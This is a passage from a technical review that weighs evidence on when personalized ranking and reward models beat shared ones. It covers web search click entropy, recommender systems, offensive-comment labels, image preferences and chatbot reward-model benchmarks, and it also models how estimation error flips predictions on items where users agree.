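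Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy divided users into thirds by how large the prediction errors were when preferences stayed the same. After preferences changed, PEARL's average rating on a 100-point scale was 3.9 points higher than Greedy's for the easiest third to predict, 1.9 points higher for the middle third, and negligibly higher for the hardest third. They explain that the model had been accurate about the easiest users, so inverting their ratings caused a sudden rise in errors, which made PEARL explore more. The model was already making large errors for the hardest users, so the change made less difference.

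PEARL and Greedy both use information about the user, so PEARL's lead measures the benefit of exploring after preferences change. It doesn't show that personalization helps most when people are predictable or agree with one another. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL was 0.3 points behind Greedy. Removing the user information from PEARL is closer to a comparison with a shared model. This lowered performance by 2.9 points overall, but the paper doesn't report the drop for each third.

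The thirds also don't correspond to contested and consensus items. A user can be hard to predict because of unusual tastes, erratic ratings or a short history, and even a predictable user will have rated both kinds of item.

An overall gain is a weighted average of the gains in the groups, so results like these can be checked quickly: the overall gain can't exceed the largest group gain. The paper's main result is an overall lead of 4.0 points, slightly more than the lead in any third, so the figures probably come from different runs or different ways of averaging.

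Results for individual users are also noisy, because most users contribute few test items. The news test had about five articles per user. When Romanova and colleagues measured how much each user's accuracy changed with a random user's history, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total change. The changes would have been almost as concentrated if the true effect had been the same for everyone, so the 51% figure is little evidence that personalization matters only for a small group of people.

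## Evidence from web search and recommendation

In web search, an item is a query, and people show their preferences by clicking results. Search engines log these clicks, and many people type the same queries, so researchers can measure disagreement without hiring raters.

### Twelve days of MSN searches

Dou, Song and Wen (2007) ran an early large test of this kind in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*. They sampled 10,000 US users of MSN, Microsoft's search engine at the time, and used 11 days of logs from August 2006 to learn about them. They took 4,639 test queries from the twelfth day, but dropped 676 because the pages users had clicked no longer appeared in the results.

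For each remaining query, they downloaded MSN's top 50 results, re-ranked them for the user, and merged the new order with MSN's. A ranking scores well if it puts the pages that the user really clicked near the top. A clicked page is worth 1 in first place, and its value halves every four places, so it is worth 0.5 in fifth place and 0.25 in ninth. The final score is a percentage of the highest possible total. These are the results for all queries:

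| Method | Information used to re-rank | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN's ranking | none about the user | 69.5 | |
| P-Click | the user's earlier clicks on the same query | 70.4 | +1.4% |
| G-Click | clicks on the same query by the 50 most similar users | 70.4 | +1.4% |
| L-Profile | topics of all the pages the user has clicked | 66.7 | −3.9% |
| S-Profile | topics of pages clicked earlier in the session | 66.8 | −3.9% |
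| LS-Profile | both topic profiles | 68.6 | −1.3% |

On these averages, personalization looks barely useful at best. Dou and colleagues then divided the queries by click entropy, which applies the usual entropy formula to each page's share of a query's clicks. Click entropy is 0 bits if everyone clicks the same page and 2 bits if four pages each get a quarter of the clicks. The query "Google" has low entropy because nearly everyone wants Google's homepage. A query like "mouse" should have higher entropy, since biologists and programmers want different pages.

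To make the entropy figures more reliable, Dou and colleagues used only queries that at least three users had made. G-Click was the best method when entropy was below 0.5, but its gain of 0.37% was not statistically significant. When entropy was 2.5 or more, P-Click improved the score by 23.7% and G-Click by 23.4%. These gains are relative to MSN's score on the same queries.

The three methods based on topic profiles made results worse when entropy was below 1.5. Dou and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office" and probably wants Microsoft's software. Because the fan's profile is full of sports topics, these methods move irrelevant pages up the list. P-Click avoids such mistakes because it changes MSN's order only if the user has clicked on results for the same query before.

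The profile methods did better on contested queries, but it isn't clear how much better. Dou and colleagues report in their results that L-Profile and LS-Profile helped when entropy was at least 1.5, but that L-Profile hurt when entropy was at least 2.5. In their conclusion, however, they say that all five methods brought significant improvements on high-entropy queries.

### Gains from repeated queries

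The click-based gains came almost entirely from people repeating their own searches. Dou and colleagues show this for the 1,707 queries on which users clicked something below the top results, so that MSN's ranking could have been better:

| Method | Queries the user had made before | Queries new to the user |
|---|---|---|
| MSN's ranking | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| P-Click | 59.5 | 47.5 |
| G-Click | 59.1 | 47.5 |
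| L-Profile | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| S-Profile | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| LS-Profile | 45.9 | 46.8 |

P-Click by design gains nothing on new queries, and G-Click gained only 0.02 points on them. G-Click probably counts each user among their own most similar users, which would explain why it nearly matches P-Click on repeated queries. The overall averages imply that repeated queries had only about 13% of the weight in this set but produced nearly all of the gain.

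A person's earlier clicks helped predict their next one, which is good evidence that differences between users are stable. But many of these users were probably looking for a page they already knew. A personalized reward model usually judges responses that the user has never seen, which is more like handling a new query. Dou and colleagues don't divide the new queries by entropy, so profiles may still have helped on the contested ones.

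### Problems with clicks as votes

Click entropy doesn't depend on which user clicked which page. If four users each click a different page, the entropy is 2 bits, and a personalized ranking could put each user's page first. If each user instead clicks all four pages, the entropy is still 2 bits, but the users agree, so personalization can't help.

Wang and Agichtein (2010) separated these cases in *Query Ambiguity Revisited* by calculating the entropy of each user's own clicks and averaging it over users. This "user entropy" is 0 when each user clicks one page and 2 bits when each clicks all four. In a month of MSN logs, the query "lyrics" had an overall entropy of 2.26 and a user entropy of 0.317, because some people visited several lyrics sites. The query "people" had an overall entropy of 1.73 but a user entropy of 0.007. Some users wanted the magazine site people.com and others wanted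 Yahoo People or People's United Bank, but each usually clicked only one.

User entropy is zero for anyone who clicks only once, so a person who picks a lyrics site at random gets the same value as a customer looking for their bank. We would need to see the same person choose again to tell the two apart, as with raters who vote only once.

Clicks also depend on the order of the results. If nearly everyone clicks the top result out of habit, a query can have low entropy even though users would prefer different pages. The order also affects the scoring, because a method that moves a relevant page up from 30th place gets no credit if the user never scrolled far enough to click it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their evaluation.

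### The potential for personalization

Asking people directly avoids the effect of rank. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) had 125 Microsoft employees judge how relevant search results were to them personally. For each query, a participant rated at least 40 results, shown in random order, as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. The study collected 699 sets of ratings on 119 queries, though only 17 queries had ratings from six or more people.

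Teevan and colleagues score a ranking for one person by giving each highly relevant result 2 points and each relevant result 1 point. They divide each result's points by the logarithm of its rank, except for the first result, which gets full credit, and add them up. They then divide the total by the highest total possible for that person, so that person's ideal ranking scores 1. If people disagree, no single ranking can score 1 for all of them. The potential for personalization is the gap between 1 and the best single ranking's average score across people, and it is the counterpart of headroom for ranked lists.

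Their example uses two people's ratings of ten results for "slr digital camera". With base-2 logarithms, the search engine's ranking scores 0.88 for one person and 0.65 for the other, an average of 0.76. The best single ranking for both averages 0.97. A better shared ranking could therefore add 0.21, and personalization could add only 0.03 more. (Teevan and colleagues report much lower scores for the search engine's ranking, 0.52 and 0.23, which don't follow from the ratings they list, but their figure of 0.97 does.)

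The gap grows with group size because one ranking has to satisfy more people. A query rated by 20 people will therefore tend to show more potential for personalization than one rated by two, even if people disagree equally about both.

People disagreed even when they seemed to want the same thing. Three participants said they wanted information about the company for the query "Microsoft". Twenty-six of the 40 results seemed relevant to at least one of them, but all three gave the same rating to only one of those 26. Some of this disagreement could be carelessness, since 40 ratings per query is a lot. The participants didn't rate the same results twice, so the measure counts any inconsistency in a person's own ratings as potential for personalization.

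Teevan and colleagues also calculated the potential from clicks on 44,002 queries. It was smaller than the potential from ratings, even on the three queries with both kinds of data. They attribute this to the influence of rank on clicks. A test based on clicks may therefore understate how much people disagree.

An actual personalized system captured little of the possible improvement. On the 699 sets of ratings, the search engine's ranking scored 0.57. Re-ranking by the text of documents on the user's computer scored 0.47, and re-ranking by the sites the user had visited scored 0.53, so both were worse than no personalization. Combining both with the search engine's ranking scored 0.59. The search engine's ranking contained information about what most people want that the personal data couldn't replace.

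In a five-week trial with 170 employees, people clicked in a special area above the results for 5.5% of queries when it showed personalized results and for 4.3% when it showed ordinary ones. But most of the queries with ordinary results matched too little in the user's files to personalize. The two sets of queries differed in more than the results shown, so the gap may not be due to personalization.

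### Deciding which queries to personalize

Since personalization helps on some queries and hurts on others, a search engine could use it selectively. Click entropy offers a simple rule for common queries, such as applying topic profiles only when entropy is above 1.5 bits. Rare queries have too few clicks to calculate it, and in the MSN sample, more than 80% of distinct queries appeared only once in 12 days.

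Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, built models that predict which queries would benefit from personalization, using features of the query, its results and people's past behavior. They found that variation in clicks was correlated with variation in people's relevance ratings but also depended on other factors, including the quality of the results and the user's task.

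Identifying queries with one obvious answer seems fairly easy. Wang and Agichtein had three lab members label 150 queries, and a classifier separated the clear ones from the rest with 90% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing "clear".

Among the 70 unclear queries, the classifier had to separate those with several meanings from those like "lyrics", where people with the same goal visit many pages. The best accuracy was 72% with user entropy and 68% without it, a difference of about three queries. *Learning Query Ambiguity Models by Using Search Logs* reports 86% accuracy at identifying ambiguous queries with a classifier that combined click and session data. With either kind of data alone, the classifier did worse than an earlier method based on the retrieved documents.

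Even a perfect ambiguity classifier would sometimes personalize queries for which most users want the same result. Wang and Agichtein's labelers marked "ako" as ambiguous because it could mean a company or the website Army Knowledge Online. Most users chose the Army site, so the query is close to a consensus item despite its ambiguity.

Selective personalization can work even when predictions are imperfect. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Web Search*, Dou, Song and colleagues trained a model to predict when a query would benefit from a particular algorithm. Personalizing only the queries it selected gave better results than personalizing all of them.

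A later study, *Selective personalization and group profiles for improved web search*, addresses the shortage of clicks by measuring how clicks and users are spread across topics instead of individual pages. Its measure correlated with human judgments of ambiguity. The study also re-ranked results using profiles of groups of users, which raised mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result) by 8%. That gain is for the re-ranking method, so it doesn't measure how much better selective personalization is than personalizing everything.

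### Controversial products and films

Recommender systems predict how a person would rate a product or film, and some studies report results separately for controversial items. In *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, Massa and Avesani (2007) used 664,824 ratings from Epinions, a website where consumers rated products from 1 to 5. They called an item controversial if the standard deviation of its ratings was above 1.5.

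Their shared method predicts the average of everyone else's ratings. Collaborative filtering, a personalized method, gives more weight to people whose past ratings resemble the user's. Another personalized method uses only the reviewers whom the user has marked as trusted. Massa and Avesani hid one rating at a time and measured how far each prediction was from it, so lower numbers are better:

| Items | Average of other ratings | Collaborative filtering | Trusted reviewers |
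|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| Controversial | 1.741 | 1.515 | 1.425 |

The plain average was the best method overall but the worst on controversial items. Collaborative filtering's overall loss to the average seems to come mostly from a lack of data, although the pattern looks like the trade-off between contested and consensus items. For users with fewer than five ratings, collaborative filtering had an error of 1.094, compared with 0.856 for the average. For users with more than ten, the two were almost equal. On MovieLens, a film dataset in which every user has rated at least 20 films, collaborative filtering had the lower overall error, at 0.730 compared with 0.815.

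The gain on controversial items is also uncertain. The average could predict every rating of these items, while collaborative filtering could predict only 45% and trusted reviewers only 25%, so their errors were measured on different sets of ratings. The definition of a controversial item also favors personalization. An item with two ratings, 1 and 5, has a standard deviation of 2 and counts as controversial. When either rating is hidden, the average is simply the other rating, which is off by four points, the largest error possible.

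Victor, Cornelis and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Analysis of Trust-Enhanced Recommenders for Controversial Items*, used a stricter definition on the same data. An item needed at least 20 ratings and a standard deviation of at least 1.4, and no two neighboring scores, such as 4 and 5, could together account for more than 60% of its ratings. Only 266 items met all three conditions.

On these items, the error was 1.34 for collaborative filtering and 1.32 for a version that weights people by trust instead of similarity, so the advantage of trust had almost disappeared. Both errors were far higher than the 0.84 and 0.86 on 266 randomly chosen popular items, as we would expect for ratings that vary more.

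Victor and colleagues didn't test predicting an item's average rating for everyone, but a rough comparison is possible. Collaborative filtering had a root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, of 1.58. For the average, this error equals the standard deviation of the item's ratings, which is at least 1.4 on these items by the paper's definition. If the standard deviation is typically around 1.5, collaborative filtering was no better than the average even where people disagreed most.

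Such items may also be too rare to affect an overall score. *Trust- and Distrust-Based Recommendations for Controversial Reviews* (Victor, Cornelis and colleagues, 2011) covers ratings of Epinions reviews instead of products. Only 28,710 of about 1.56 million reviews, under 2%, met a looser definition of controversial.

In *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks*, Golbeck tested a similar idea on FilmTrust, a website where about 500 members rated films from half a star to four stars. Members also rated how much they trusted their friends' taste in films, and the site predicted a member's rating by weighting friends' ratings by that trust. Overall, these personalized predictions were no more accurate than a film's average rating. But when a member's own rating was at least half a star from the average, the personalized prediction was significantly closer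 to the member's rating than the average was. For example, one member gave *A Clockwork Orange* half a star when the average was three, and the site predicted exactly half a star.

Golbeck sorted individual ratings by how far they were from the average, rather than sorting films by how much people disagreed about them. This has the same fault as sorting items by a shared model's mistakes. If a film averages three stars out of a maximum of four, any rating at least a star and a half from the average must be 1.5 stars or lower. A method that predicted two stars for everyone would be a full star closer than the average to all of those ratings, without using any information about the members.

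Since the personalized predictions were no better overall, they presumably did worse on ratings close to the average. A fairer test would sort films by how much the other members disagreed about them. FilmTrust may have enough data for this, because it asked new members to rate any films they had seen from a list of 50 classics.

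## Evidence from text labels, images and chatbot responses

In web search, personalization helped most on contested queries, but nearly all of that gain came from people repeating their own searches. Studies of text labels, images and chatbot responses mostly test models on items the user has never judged, which is closer to what a preference model has to do. However, few report accuracy separately for contested and consensus items.

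### Offensive comments

In studies of abusive language, an item is a single comment, which raters label as aggressive or not. *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues, 2021) compared general detectors of aggressive comments with personalized ones, since people perceive such comments differently. It found that the more controversial the content was, the more personalization improved the predictions. This compares items within one task, so it is direct evidence about which items the gain comes from.

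The share of the total gain that comes from controversial comments also depends on how common they are. Kazienko (2022), a co-author, reports that about 51% of Wikipedia comments are controversial when labeled for aggression, 48% when labeled for personal attack and 40.5% when labeled for toxicity. For aggression, controversial comments would produce over half of the total gain if their average gain was even slightly larger than that of other comments. For toxicity, their average gain would have to be about 1.5 times as large.

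These shares may overstate how much people disagree. The toxicity data has about ten labels per comment. If a single dissenting label makes a comment controversial, a comment that 95% of people consider harmless would qualify 40% of the time.

A later paper led by Kanclerz, *What If Ground Truth Is Subjective?* (2022), tested personalized detectors on three hate-speech datasets. It introduced a way to split the data that prevents information from leaking between training and testing. Every model that used information about the user still did significantly better than the general ones. This makes the overall gain more credible but doesn't show which comments it came from.

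*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) also predicts each annotator's label, but uses the predictions to reach one decision for everyone. The developer chooses a jury of people whose views should count, and the system combines their predicted labels. The choice of jury matters only for contested comments, since any jury would reach the same decision on a comment that everyone labels alike. Settling disagreements this way still requires accurate predictions for those contested comments.

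More disagreement doesn't always lead to a larger gain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, gave language models background details about a rater and measured how much closer this brought their predictions to the rater's actual ratings. The shared baseline was the same model without those details. They sorted texts by the entropy of their ratings and by the standard deviation, which measures how far apart the ratings are. These are their results for a dataset of politeness ratings, with their own examples of each pattern:

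| Example ratings | Entropy | Standard deviation | Improvement from background details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | high (1.52 bits) | low (0.75) | largest |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | low (0.72 bits) | low (0.40) | in between |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 | low (0.97 bits) | high (1.96) | smallest |

Texts with high values on both measures also fell in between.

The ratings 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 come from two opposed camps, so a personalized model could gain the most on this kind of item, but a wrong guess would also increase its error the most. A model with no information about the rater might predict the average, 2.4. To do better, a personalized model has to move its prediction a long way toward 0 or 4, and moving it the wrong way greatly increases the error. Hu and Collier make a similar point about texts with high values on both measures.

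A rater's background details may not be enough to tell which camp they belong to. Kazienko recommends learning about people from surveys or from texts they have already labeled. A person's earlier labels are probably a better guide to their views than their age or education.

### Whose taste do image scores predict?

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, showed 165 people pairs of photographs and asked which they enjoyed more. Participants could also say they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the photographs too different to compare, and the researchers counted all three answers as ties. The photographs came from an existing dataset that gives each one an average quality score. The shared baseline predicted that everyone would choose the photograph with the higher score, or answer with a tie if the scores were close.

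This baseline was right 42.7% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three outcomes. Its accuracy for individuals ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%. Goree and colleagues conclude that the average scores represent some people's tastes much better than others'.

The range is weak evidence for this, because each person's accuracy comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the scores suited everyone equally well, people's accuracies would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Among 165 people, the lowest would then typically be about 28% and the highest about 57%, which is almost exactly what the study found.

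Goree and colleagues used 20 pairs per person to personalize an existing model that predicts a photograph's general appeal. On the other 80 pairs, average accuracy did not change significantly, but its standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the variation expected by chance leaves a rise from about 3 points to about 12. Personalization therefore seems to have helped some people and hurt others by similar amounts.

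The study doesn't show whether the gains and losses fell on contested pairs. All participants judged 20 shared pairs, so those have enough votes to measure disagreement. On one, over 80% of participants chose the same photograph and only 5% chose the other. But the researchers used the shared pairs to train the personalized model and tested it on 80 other pairs per person, each judged only by that person. They released the data, so an evaluator could instead train on each person's 80 pairs and test on the 20 shared ones.

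It was also hard to predict when a person's choice would differ from the average scores. Demographics, photographic qualities and image content together explained only 2.3% of the variation in whether choices matched the scores, and no demographic factor was statistically significant. Choices matched more often when the two photographs differed a lot in color harmony, and less often when one showed a rifle or a military uniform.

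Goree warns in *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* that results like these depend on who takes part. A model that adapts well to the people in a test may fail for people whose tastes differ in other ways.

### Image pairs on which users conflict

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, with about 15 raters per image. They trained a personalized model, PAMELA, on these ratings and two older datasets. Its inputs are the image, the prompt, the user's demographics, and a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. For a new user, it uses their existing ratings of 15 images to find the five most similar known users, then averages those users' lists.

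The researchers also tested PAMELA on pairs of images that different users ranked in opposite orders:

| Test pairs | Users | PAMELA | Best shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | new | 66.31% | 64.27% |
| Conflicting | known | 61.44% | not reported |
| Conflicting | new | 55.23% | not reported |

Maerten and colleagues assume, without testing, that a shared model would score 50% on the conflicting pairs. They also report no accuracy for pairs on which users agreed, so the results don't show whether PAMELA gained more on the conflicting ones.

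The 50% assumption is exact if only two people rated both images, but a shared model could score 67% when raters split 2 to 1. The test images averaged about 11 ratings each from known users and fewer than three from new users. Unless people rated the same batches of images, most pairs probably had few raters in common, so 50% may be close to the truth. If so, PAMELA's 61.44% is good evidence that it learned individual tastes.

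The gain for new users is smaller, and it probably doesn't explain most of PAMELA's overall lead. The 27 new users rated about 90 test images each, which gives roughly 80,000 to 110,000 possible comparisons, depending on whether they include the 15 images used to learn each person's taste. The 13,000 conflicting comparisons make up 12% to 17% of these. Even if PAMELA gained five points on them, they would contribute less than one point to its two-point lead. The rest must come from other pairs, though some of those may also be contested, because many pairs probably had only one rater.

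Some of PAMELA's lead may have nothing to do with individual taste, because the best shared model, HPSv3, had not trained on these ratings. The lead also depends on how many images a new user has rated. With five rated images, PAMELA scored about 64%, slightly below HPSv3. The version with 15 images and five similar users was the best of 11 reported on the test set, so its score of 66.31% is probably a little too high.

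A fairer comparison removes the list of numbers that represents the user's taste and keeps the rest of the model. Averaged over the paper's own dataset and the two older ones, removing the list lowered accuracy for known users from 73.1% to 71.2%. For new users, whose list is estimated from similar users, removing it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 71.9%. The reduced model still received demographic information, so it wasn't a fully shared model.

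People also conflict on some pairs because they have no real preference between the images. They rated the images on a slider, so two images they liked equally would rarely get the same score, and the test treats even a tiny difference as a preference. Two people who like the images equally will therefore appear to disagree about half the time, which may partly explain why accuracy on conflicting pairs is so low. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs with close scores, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and its lead over HPSv3 widened slightly, but they don't report results for conflicting pairs with the near-ties removed.

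In a separate experiment, six known users compared images made by repeatedly rewriting a prompt to raise PAMELA's score. The results imply that images tuned to the viewer would beat images tuned to someone else about 54% of the time, and that images tuned to someone else would beat the originals about 53% of the time. Only about half of the improvement was therefore specific to the viewer.

### Comparing chatbot datasets

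Dong and colleagues trained shared and personalized reward models on three datasets. These are the results with the most training data, using the personalized method that scored highest on all three:

| Dataset | Items with any disagreement | Items with at least 30% dissent | Shared model | Personalized model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 49% | 86% | +37 points |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 74% | 88% | +14 points |
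| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 64% | 68% | +4 points |

The gain rises with the share of items on which anyone disagrees. But it doesn't consistently rise with the share of highly disputed items, since PersonalLLM has fewer of those than TL;DR but a larger gain.

The datasets also differ in other ways that affect the gain. P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM use simulated users, while TL;DR uses people, who are less consistent. TL;DR consists of summaries, while the other two cover a wider range of requests. Training data ranges from 35,000 comparisons for TL;DR to 100,000 for PersonalLLM. The amount matters a lot, because the same method gained only 5 points on P-SOUPS with 1,000 comparisons and 37 points with 50,000.

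Even if disagreement did cause the larger gains, comparing datasets wouldn't show which items improved. About 13% of PersonalLLM's items are unanimous. A model that gained 14 points on both unanimous and disputed items would have about the same overall gain as one that gained 16 points on disputed items and nothing on the rest. Comparing unanimous and disputed items within a dataset can distinguish these cases, while keeping the raters, training data and models the same.

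Disagreement didn't guarantee a gain from personalization, either. On P-SOUPS, two of the personalized methods scored 50% and 51%, barely above the shared model. One of them only added the user's ID to the prompt.

Dong and colleagues compare gains between users in PersonalLLM rather than between items. The best personalized method gained 0 to 30 points for each of the eight simulated users. About 78% of the total gain went to the three users whom the shared model predicted worst. This fits the idea that people who often disagree with the majority benefit most. However, a low starting score leaves more room for any improvement, and the results don't show whether these users gained on contested items.

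### Changing how much simulated users differ

PersonalLLM allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can change how much its users differ while using the same prompts and responses. They do this by adjusting α, which controls how evenly each user's weights are spread over the ten reward models. When α is small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so users who follow different models often disagree. Increasing α evens out the weights and makes users' tastes more similar.

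Two 2026 papers tested the same three values of α. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces VRF, a method that estimates how certain it is about each user's taste and learns less from uncertain predictions. Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL. These accuracies are averages over known and new users:

| α | Shared model in VRF's test | VRF | Gain | Shared model in PerSPL's test | PerSPL | Gain |
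|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (most diverse) | 90.4% | 95.3% | +4.9 | 81.7% | 92.9% | +11.2 |
| 0.01 | 91.1% | 95.1% | +4.0 | 82.0% | 93.3% | +11.3 |
| 0.1 (least diverse) | 94.7% | 96.6% | +1.9 | 88.9% | 95.6% | +6.7 |

In both papers, the gain is much larger at the two most diverse settings than at the least diverse one. It changes little between 0.001 and 0.01, and the mathematics of the setting explains why. When α is the same for all ten weights, the expected sum of their squares is:

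(α + 1) / (10α + 1)

The sum is 1 if a user follows a single reward model and 0.1 if all ten have equal weight. Dividing 1 by the sum gives roughly how many reward models matter to each user. The result is 1.0 when α is 0.001, 1.1 when α is 0.01, and 1.8 when α is 0.1. The two lowest settings therefore produce almost the same kind of user. Even at 0.1, which the VRF paper labels "near uniform", most users depend on one or two reward models. Neither paper tests a setting where users nearly agree, so we don't know whether the gain would fall to zero there.

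The size of the gain also depends heavily on the test. At the most diverse setting, the two shared models' scores differ by almost nine points. In VRF's test, a model chooses between a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, which should be easy. VRF's test also has 1,000 known users to train on, compared with 100 in PerSPL's. The personalized method LoRe scored 1.4 points below the shared model in VRF's test and 10.2 points above it in PerSPL's. All four older personalized methods in VRF's test scored below the shared model at every value of α.

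A growing gain doesn't prove that the personalized models improved on contested items in particular. PerSPL removed 60% to 63% of the shared model's errors at all three settings, so its gain grew because the shared model made more errors. Greater diversity probably caused those extra errors, but a method that fixed 60% of errors of every kind would produce the same results. VRF's results are somewhat more convincing, because the share of errors it removed rose from 36% at the least diverse setting to 51% at the most diverse.

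Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses on five qualities and simulated users weight those ratings differently. Here the pattern depends on the shared model used for comparison:

| α | Trained shared model | Skywork V2 | PerSPL | Gain over trained model | Gain over Skywork V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (more diverse) | 53.1% | 62.5% | 65.5% | +12.4 | +3.0 |
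| 0.1 (less diverse) | 63.1% | 67.2% | 71.4% | +8.3 | +4.2 |

Xu and colleagues used Skywork V2, an existing shared reward model, without further training. It beat the shared model they trained on the users' choices, so it is the better baseline. PerSPL's gain over Skywork V2 is smaller when users are more diverse. Greater diversity leaves more room for personalization to help, but it may also make each user's preferences harder to learn from 50 choices.

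### Human raters, simulated users and new users

Only a few areas have direct evidence from human raters that most of the gain from personalization comes from contested items. The result for aggressive comments is the clearest outside web search, and PAMELA's score on conflicting pairs shows that individual taste in images is partly predictable. For chatbot responses, the claim is plausible but largely untested. None of these chatbot studies sorts human-judged items by disagreement and compares a shared model with a personalized one on each group. PersonalRewardBench can't provide this comparison because it keeps only items its filters treat as contested.

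Reddit TL;DR could provide such a test. VRF was about 2 points more accurate than the shared model on this dataset, and the test set has about 29,000 comparisons from known users. If 10% to 20% of these come from the pool that many raters judged, several thousand would also have other people's votes. That should be enough to see whether the 2-point gain comes mostly from contested summaries.

The claim is better established for simulated users than for real people. In the test with two simulated users who rank pets, the gain from personalization was about seven times as large on the contested pairs as on the full dataset. The PersonalLLM results also support the claim. But real people are less consistent than simulated users, so their gain on contested items should be smaller.

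There is good evidence that personalization can help new users, but little evidence about which items it helps on. On PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues found that one method reached 83% after 30 choices from a new simulated user, while the shared model scored 74%. The gains for real people are usually smaller. VRF gained 2.0 points for new users on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM, while PerSPL gained 2.9 on Chatbot Arena and 5.8 on TL;DR with 100 labels per known user.

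Disagreement can also make personalization worse for new users, because a wrong guess about someone's taste leads to larger errors when tastes differ widely. In VRF's test on PersonalLLM, the PReF method scored 4.2 points below the shared model for new users at the least diverse setting and 9.4 points below it at the most diverse one. For known users at the most diverse setting, PReF scored 4.1 points above the shared model.

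## How personalized reward models lose accuracy on agreed items

A personalized reward model estimates each user's taste from a limited number of choices, and errors in that estimate affect every pair of responses it scores, including pairs on which all users agree. If the error on one of these consensus items is large enough, the model wrongly predicts that the user will choose the response everyone else rejects.

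### A simple model of estimation error

Suppose a personalized model scores a pair of responses like this:

personalized score gap = m + a + e

Here m is the margin by which a shared model puts the better response ahead, a is how far the user's own taste moves that margin, and e is the error in the model's estimate of a. On a consensus item, assume that a is zero. If e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the model makes the wrong prediction whenever e is below −m:

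probability of a flip = Φ(−m / s)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. When m is 1, the model flips 2.3% of predictions if s is 0.5 and 15.9% if s is 1.

The error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so halving s takes four times as many. If s is 1 after 25 choices, the flip rates look like this:

| Choices from the user | s | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
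|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 41% | 33% | 19% |
| 25 | 1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 16% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Personalization reduces accuracy first on items with small reward margins, and it continues to do so after the other items are no longer affected. Some consensus items probably have small margins, because the shared models in *Diverging Preferences* gave similar margins to agreed and disputed pairs. If margins reflected agreement, this loss would matter little, because a Bradley-Terry model needs a margin of about three to predict that 95% of people will choose the same response.

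The size of the error also depends on how much the two responses differ. If a model misjudges how much a user likes detail, the mistake matters only when one response is more detailed. The two 53-word necklace answers differ only in which metal they name as more expensive, so they get almost the same adjustment and the error cancels out. If the incorrect answer were also 300 words longer, a mistake about the user's taste for length could decide the prediction.

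Some flips correct mistakes, because the shared model is wrong on some consensus items. Suppose it is right on 90% of consensus items, every margin has size 1, and s is 1. The error then flips 15.9% of both the right and the wrong predictions, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 × 15.9 − 0.1 × 15.9 = 12.7 percentage points.

This model covers only random error. A personalized model can also apply a user's real taste, such as a preference for confident answers, to pairs where it shouldn't count. More choices from that user won't fix this if they all come from contested items.

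### What happens with few choices per user

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* comes close to measuring how much accuracy is lost to estimation error alone. It uses Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons between chatbot responses made by people in five countries. The researchers fitted a shared scoring direction to 140 users, then learned a personal adjustment for each of 60 new users. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adding the personal adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when they were learned from five choices per user, 1.1 with ten, 0.3 with 25 and 0.5 with 50.

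These differences are about as large as the variation over three runs, so each could be due to chance, but none is a gain. For known users, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The adjustments therefore had little benefit on this dataset, and the drop with five or ten choices probably comes from noise. The paper doesn't separate contested from consensus items.

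Memorization can cause a larger drop in accuracy. On the same dataset, LoRe got 99.5% of its training comparisons right but only 61% of the test comparisons, about three points below the test accuracy of the reward model it started from.

Small samples also hurt personalized reward models more where users agree more. Dong and colleagues found that, with 1,000 training comparisons, separate reward models for each user scored 24 points above the shared model on P-SOUPS and 6 points above it on PersonalLLM, but 3 points below it on Reddit TL;DR. Users are unanimous on about half of the items in TL;DR, 13% in PersonalLLM and none in P-SOUPS. Estimation error would produce this pattern, but TL;DR is also the only one of the three datasets with real raters, which might explain it too.

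In another test, fine-tuning a shared model on a new PersonalLLM user's choices lowered its accuracy from 74% to 71% with 30 choices, 73% with 100 and 72% with 300. These simulated users never contradict themselves, so careless choices can't explain the loss. Group Preference Optimization beat the shared model with the same 30 choices, so the method matters too.

Language models that learn from examples in the prompt show a similar effect. In tests by He and colleagues, a judge's accuracy on harmlessness was 45.2% with no examples from the rater, 44.4% with one and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it was 49.6%, 49.1% and 51.9%. A single example can show only one of the three possible answers, which may have biased the judge toward that answer.

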